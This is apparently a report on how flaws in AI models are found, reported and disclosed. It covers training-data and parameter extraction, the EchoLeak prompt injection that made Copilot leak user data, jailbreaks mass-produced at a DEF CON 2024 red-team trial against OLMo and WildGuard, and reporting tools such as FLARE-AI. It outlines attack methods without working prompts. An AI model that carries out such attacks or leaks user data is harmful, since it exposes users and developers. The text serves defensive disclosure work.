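| Parts of production models | Late 2023 | 11 March 2024 | About three months | Limits on programming interfaces |
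| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About five months | A change on Microsoft's servers |

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT could repeat passages from its training data word for word, including personal details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about 200 dollars. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing, as Project Zero would have done. They distinguished their exploit, which a filter could block, from the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised the data. The deadline suited the exploit better, because a developer can add a filter within 90 days, but removing what the model has memorised may mean training it again.

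The second case involved several companies. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described how a customer could work out some of a hosted model's parameters from its answers. The researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and some that were not. OpenAI and Google then changed their programming interfaces to make the attack harder. At OpenAI's request, the researchers left one number describing a model's size out of the paper. The flaw lay partly in what the interfaces let customers request, so the companies could restrict those features without changing the models. This was much closer to ordinary CVD than most AI flaws allow, although customers who had used the features lost some functionality.

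The security firm Aim Security found EchoLeak, a prompt injection that could make Microsoft's office assistant leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Only one supplier had to act, yet this flaw stayed secret the longest. Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025 and said no customers had been affected. It gave the flaw a CVE number, so there is a public record even though the repair was on Microsoft's own servers.

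A strict 90-day rule would have made EchoLeak public in April, before the fix was complete. Customers could have switched Copilot off, but many would not have heard in time, and anyone could have used the attack. But keeping the flaw secret meant that companies used a vulnerable assistant for months without knowing it. Three famous cases cannot show the right deadline for AI, but they do suggest that the number of suppliers is a poor guide to how long a repair will take.

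### Which flaws to publish early

The table rates four kinds of flaw by how much value for defense knowledge of the flaw loses if would-be attackers get it too soon. The ratings are based on the arguments above, not on measurements, and individual flaws can differ from the rating for their kind.

| Kind of flaw | Example | How rival the knowledge is | Disclosure that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Hidden text makes an assistant leak emails | High before a fix, and often moderate afterwards | Private report to all developers likely to be affected, then publication without reusable attacks |
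| Misuse | A certain wording gets a model to help build a weapon | High, and lasting for open-weight copies | Private report, then publication of the weakness but not the wording |
| Privacy | A model repeats personal data from its training | High until the developer blocks the method | CVD with a deadline, without ever publishing the personal data |
| Bias | A hospital's model underrates one group's symptoms | Usually none | Early publication, after a short check |

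Misuse flaws deserve the most caution because the attacker is the model's own user, and ordinary people can do little to protect themselves. Even so, the wording that gets past the safeguards is unlikely to stay secret if it is easy to find. Publishing only that the safeguards fail, and how often, lets governments and customers judge the developer's claims and helps attackers less than publishing the wording would.

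A privacy flaw can put people at risk even if they have never used the model. If the model has memorized their telephone numbers, they cannot remove them from its parameters, so an early warning does little for them, while publishing the method for extracting the numbers could expose them all. The method usually becomes much less useful to attackers once the developer of a hosted model blocks it, but the numbers remain sensitive for as long as their owners keep them.

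A bias flaw usually needs no attacker to cause harm. Suppose a hospital's model underrates one group's symptoms, so that 20 patients a week wait too long for treatment. If the finder keeps the flaw secret for 90 days while the developer retrains the model, about 260 patients will wait too long. If the finder publishes, doctors can start checking that group's patients by hand the same day. Publishing gives nobody a new way to hurt these patients, so the delay harms them without protecting anyone.

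The main reason to delay publishing a flaw is that the finder may be wrong. Cattell and colleagues note that a report of bias may itself come from a biased sample, and outsiders may be unable to tell. A false alarm could lead doctors to distrust a model that treats the group in question fairly. The developer should therefore have time, perhaps a week or two, to examine the finder's data and prepare an answer, but publication need not wait for a fix.

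## Proposals for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI models

Someone who thinks a hospital's AI model underrates one group's symptoms needs somebody to check the claim. With conventional software, the supplier usually checks reported flaws, and if it wrongly rejects a report, the person who reported it can publish code that demonstrates the flaw. AI developers and their critics have few such customs. Since 2024, researchers have proposed ways to decide what counts as a flaw, protect the people who look for flaws, and get one report to every developer that needs it.

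### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a process in which each model is judged by what its developer has promised. They call this the main difference from the CVE system, which applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product. The developer publishes these promises in an extended model card, a document that describes the model. The card's statement of intent gives the model's purpose and, where possible, measurable targets. Its statement of scope sets the limits, mainly by listing known problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year.

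One of their examples is a program that detects malicious software. Its maker promises that it will flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000, and says there are no plans to catch malicious programs disguised by "packing", a kind of compression. Suppose a customer scans 10,000 harmless files and gets 25 false alarms. A detector that met the promised limit would raise no more than ten on average, and would reach 25 in fewer than one such test in 10,000, so the customer has good evidence of a flaw. Another customer who gets a packed program past the detector has not found a reportable flaw, because the card excludes packed programs.

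A finder submits the inputs, the model's outputs and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The developer checks that the samples show what the finder claims and then decides whether they breach the card. It can ask for more data or reject the report for using biased samples.

A finder whose report is rejected can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, much as MITRE handles disputes over CVE numbers in software. The panel would be useful for AI because often only the developer has the data needed to settle a dispute. It could examine confidential data that the developer would not show the finder, and decide whether the data resolve the complaint. Cattell and colleagues expect the two sides to settle most cases without the panel. Unless a law required developers to take part, the panel would have power only over those that had agreed to accept its decisions.

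They also want software to rerun the finder's samples automatically, which would confirm the report and give the developer ready-made test data. The system would keep the samples and rerun them on later versions, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next. Because a model's answers vary, the system would have to run most samples many times.

The obvious weakness is that a developer can avoid flaw reports by promising less about its model. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive model card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a model from the French company Mistral. Other developers were meant to adapt the Mistral model and build it into their own systems.

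Their partial answer is a "common use" clause. Every three or six months, the developer would review how people use the model. If a use had passed a threshold, such as a share of users, the developer would have to accept reports about it even if the card had never mentioned it. For example, if the threshold were 5 per cent and one user in ten asked a chatbot about medical symptoms, bad medical advice would be reportable. The clause works less well for rare but dangerous uses, which might stay below any threshold. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer's count of its own users.

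### The trial at DEF CON 2024

Cattell wrote on the website of AI Village, which hosted the first trial of the process, that the paper did not discuss the process's drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested it. The published version does list a few limitations, including the lack of a standard for model cards.

The trial took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants wrote 200 flaw reports in two days. The participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screened out harmful requests and answers. The organisers gave OLMo a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, including that it supported all common uses of a language model. They offered 10,000 dollars in bounties and paid out 7,400.

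The judges came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety. They asked whether each reported problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not show the judges only the failures, as someone testing a commercial chatbot at home could.

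Most participants targeted the safeguards, typically by submitting a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. In security, one working attack is enough to prove a vulnerability, but the judges wanted to know whether the safeguards failed more often, or more widely, than the model card implied. A single prompt was not enough to establish that. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review.

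This discouraged people, so during the first day the organisers introduced two grades of bounty. An interesting single prompt earned 50 dollars, and proof of a systematic failure earned 500. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks, and 200 of them at 50 dollars each would have emptied the prize fund. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying the small bounty for jailbreaks.

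One security engineer was frustrated when the judges refused his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying for jailbreaks. He kept talking to them and learned to show that the filter failed systematically. He earned 2,350 dollars, nearly a third of all the money paid, including two 500-dollar bounties and a 1,000-dollar bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the small payments. One man's experience is weak evidence, but rewarding beginners for a promising example makes sense if the developer also limits how many it will buy.

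Another participant, who had a background in policy research, read the card's broad claims as covering legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues say this change makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases a chatbot had made up. That seems optimistic, because the model still gave the same advice after the change, and a busy lawyer may never read a model card. The new wording is more useful to a company deciding whether to build a legal product on OLMo. The exclusion might not last under the common-use clause if enough people kept asking OLMo about the law.

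The legal case also raised the question of how to write a card. A developer can claim that its model is suitable for nearly everything and exclude each use that turns out to be unsafe, as happened here, or it can list the uses it has tested and treat all others as unsupported. With the second method, users know more about what they can rely on, but a developer can disown almost any harm by keeping the list short. McGregor and colleagues think a mixture of the two is probably best.

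The judges found one problem themselves while reading the reports. They had expected WildGuard to block a harmful request with a fixed refusal, but the version at DEF CON passed the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. The weakness came from how the organisers had joined the two models, and each model could still have matched its own description. McGregor and colleagues therefore conclude that a card has to describe the whole system. If hundreds of companies build a model into their products, each product would need its own card.

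Judging harm was difficult even with a detailed card. The same answer might help a criminal or a student, and some material that is illegal in one country is celebrated in another. The panel also had to decide whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. It could consult specialists, including legal experts, and the participants were mostly hackers who sent similar kinds of report. The developer of a popular chatbot would receive more varied complaints, about medicine, law and religion, from all over the world. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers consider prohibiting any use for which they cannot judge reports.

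The trial tested reporting much more thoroughly than disclosure. OLMo's own safety team made the decisions, and volunteers argued the participants' side, so the event is weak evidence of how an independent panel would treat an unwilling company. The event also took place entirely in public over one weekend. McGregor and colleagues leave open what a developer should disclose and when.

### Safe harbors for AI research

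The hackers at DEF CON had permission to attack OLMo. A researcher who attacks a commercial model often breaks the company's terms of service, because someone testing whether a chatbot will help to plan a crime sends the same requests as someone planning one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that leading companies' terms ruled out independent tests for most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

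"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks AI developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure policy. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because a company that promises not to sue could still close the accounts their research depends on.

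The technical promise to protect researchers' accounts is harder to keep, since anyone planning a crime could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets a protected account. This would exclude most impostors, but it might also exclude talented hackers who don't belong to an institution. Alternatively, they propose a transparent appeals process for researchers whose accounts have been suspended. Anyone could use it, but they would have to stop their research until the company answered.

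Longpre and colleagues start from the US Department of Justice's 2022 definition of "good faith". It covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve safety. Longpre and colleagues extend it to unwanted behaviour by AI models. Even a clear definition gives limited protection if the company alone applies it, because the company may be least inclined to accept that researchers acted in good faith when their findings are most embarrassing.

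The paper describes researchers who choose milder subjects to stay out of trouble, wait for others to go first, or share a finding only with close contacts. Sharing it only with contacts spreads knowledge of the flaw without informing the developer, who could fix it. The evidence comes largely from the authors' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so it shows that the fear is real but not how much research it prevents.

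Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, some researchers also requested one for studying harmful, biased or otherwise undesirable output from generative AI. Groups representing the film, music and games industries opposed it as too broad, as did groups that license DVD and Blu-ray protection. The NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, supported an exemption.

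The researchers did not get a copyright exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that an exemption would not have solved their problem, because companies control their own services and could still suspend accounts, limit the number of requests and change models without notice. The office also noted that most federal trial courts do not count logging in with a valid password as circumvention, even if the user breaks the terms of service. It quoted Longpre and colleagues' own warning that legal safe harbors do not prevent suspensions.

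In its decision, the office accepted that the research mattered and found that, if section 1201 did apply, the fair use considerations would all favour the researchers. But the decision gave them no formal protection and did not cover contracts or anti-hacking laws. The NTIA thought that certain prompts might count as circumvention.

The office's report also mentions that suspensions had led outsiders to concentrate on Meta's open-weight models, which researchers can download and test without an account that could be suspended. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers would rather test deployed systems with millions of users, where a flaw puts more people at risk immediately.

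HackerOne, which handles curl's vulnerability reports, pointed out another gap to the office. A developer may invite researchers to test its model while the companies that use the model in their own products do not. In January 2026, HackerOne published a safe-harbor framework for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing of their own systems. They cannot make that promise for anyone else, so a researcher who tests a bank's chatbot needs the bank's agreement as well as the model developer's.

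### Where developers take reports

Researchers who are free to test a model still have to find out where to send the results. For their work on FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows those four as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Form | What it accepted | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication |
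|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through the bounty company Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No | No |

Three of the four forms were for vulnerabilities, so they suited someone who had made an assistant leak emails better than someone who had found that it treated one group of users unfairly. Even for attacks, the rules on what to report where were confusing. Google distinguished four kinds of prompt attack, accepted three of them in its bounty programme, and sent complaints about a model's content elsewhere. Anthropic also had a bounty for getting around its models' safeguards, but only for people it had invited.

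Many AI researchers did not know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Some people posted jailbreaks on social media instead. A finder who does this may not object to private reporting, but full disclosure is easiest if nobody has told her where to report.

Most of the forms also left out information that a developer needs to decide how quickly to act. Across the 12 systems, only CERT/CC and Google asked finders whether they had already published the flaw or were about to. A developer that knows an attack will soon be public can prepare a temporary filter beforehand.

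### Rivals' reluctance to share

Reporting a flaw to one developer may leave the others exposed, because a single attack often works on several models. In a 2025 position paper, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors proposed a centre to coordinate reports of flaws that affect several developers. They also called for standard flaw reports, rules of engagement that tell researchers what kinds of testing are acceptable, and disclosure programmes, run by developers, that cover a broad range of flaws. The later FLARE-AI paper adopts their broad definition of a flaw and cites them to support its complaint that reporting is not streamlined.

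A coordination centre would do for AI models what CERT/CC does for software that many suppliers share. Longpre and colleagues report that CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE had already begun to handle AI vulnerabilities but received few reports of AI flaws. A new centre might therefore do no better than a well-advertised AI desk at an existing one. But it could more easily handle bias and other flaws that involve no attacker, which security agencies have less experience judging.

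Developers have a commercial reason to keep quiet about flaws. If two companies' models share a flaw and one company finds it, that company can repair its own model and say nothing. Customers may then see the attack succeed only against its rival. The company has more reason to share what it knows if it expects to need the rival's help later. A centre that coordinates disclosure might make this exchange easier, since neither company would have to approach its competitor directly.

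Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. Yet in their comparison, they credited three of the four developer forms with some process for sharing and coordination. Both findings could be true if developers seldom use these processes to share reports with competitors, or if they share them privately.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced a private agreement for members to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement could get warnings quickly to the companies with the most users, but it does less for small developers outside the Forum, whose weaker models may need those warnings most.

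### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI gets around this reluctance by leaving the sharing to the finder, so no developer has to help a rival. The finder fills in one form and chooses recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and the software sends the report to each recipient. This only works for flaws that outsiders report through FLARE-AI. If a company's own staff discover a flaw, or a finder uses the company's own form, its competitors may still never hear of it.

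The form begins with three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, FLARE-AI stops the ordinary report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material, even as evidence, is a crime in many places. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, gave any guidance on this.

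The other two answers sort the reports into four types.

| | Nobody could misuse it | Somebody could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| No harm yet | Hazard | Vulnerability |
| Harm has happened | Real-world incident | Security incident |

The finder then sees only the questions that apply. Someone reporting a chatbot that gives wrong doses, for example, does not have to describe an attacker's methods. Six fields are compulsory, and the finder can complete up to 30. When she names the model, FLARE-AI lists the developer's policies that the model may have violated and suggests who should receive the report. It produces a file in a standard format, so that recipients' software can sort the report and convert it for their own databases.

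This design came partly from consultations with 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Finders wanted a short form, while the people receiving the reports wanted details. Existing forms differed widely in length, with seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on one run by MITRE.

The designers made some smaller changes at the experts' suggestion. They changed the heading "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded as if the finder were confessing to something. They also split the question about severity in two, after academic researchers pointed out that a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to any one user but a great deal to society as a whole.

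FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so finders do not have to settle what a flaw is before they report it. This mostly postpones the argument about definitions, because the recipient still has to classify the report and decide what to do. Even the sample report in the FLARE-AI paper is open to dispute. It describes the extraction of part of a commercial model's parameters, which researchers had done in a controlled study and disclosed to the affected companies. The sample records harm as having already happened, but a coordinator might reasonably call it a vulnerability that nobody had yet used for harm, and give it a different priority.

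Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers corrected the points that confused them. These tests provide good evidence about the form, but not about what happens after someone submits a report. Several organisations have promised to receive reports from FLARE-AI, which does not commit them to fixing the flaws. The experts consulted came mostly from North America and Europe, so people elsewhere may run into problems that the consultations missed.

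### Too many reports

Making reports easier to send moves work from finders to recipients. If finders wrote 200 reports and sent each to 12 organisations, the organisations would have 2,400 messages to read in total. The researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted expected many near-duplicates, since a person or a program can change a few words in a prompt and submit it as a new flaw. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, because a search for identical text would miss most near-duplicates.

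The judges at DEF CON coped by giving each report a quick check and studying only those that passed. Suppose, for illustration, that a full review takes an hour and a five-minute check turns away three-quarters of the reports. Reviewing 200 reports would then take about 67 hours instead of 200. But a hurried reader may turn away a serious flaw because the finder explained it badly.

McGregor and colleagues also recommend reputation systems. Bugcrowd, which handled the reports at DEF CON, normally gives people with a good record access to more programmes, and its clients can filter out those with a poor one. This should work well against people who send reports in bulk hoping for payment. But FLARE-AI allows anonymous reporting to protect finders from retaliation, and reputation systems are hard to combine with this because an anonymous finder has no record to check.

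A finder's reputation can also be misleading. At DEF CON, the judges rejected the security engineer's first reports, and a strict filter might have shut him out before he produced the best work of the event. It would be safer to use a finder's record to decide which reports to read first, and still read the others eventually.

A coordinator could reduce the work by checking each report once and passing on only those it had confirmed, so that twelve developers would not have to repeat the same tests. This would delay the reports, and the coordinator might itself be overwhelmed, as the curl maintainers were with only one project to look after.

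### Keeping the reports safe

A centre that received reports of every AI flaw would concentrate the risk of a leak, as Gold Eagle does for software vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and designed FLARE-AI to be stateless by default, so a finder can write a report, download it and send it herself without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers.

The finished system might not be able to work entirely this way. The paper's technical appendix describes recipients retrieving reports selectively and exporting them in bulk, which seems to require somebody to store them. Once the finder has sent a report, every recipient also has a copy that could leak, so FLARE-AI can increase the risk that any one flaw leaks even though it avoids putting thousands of them in one place.

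FLARE-AI limits the damage by giving developers the full technical details while sending incident databases only public information. A finder whose jailbreak works on four companies' models could therefore send the exact wording to those companies and tell everyone else only that the safeguards can fail.
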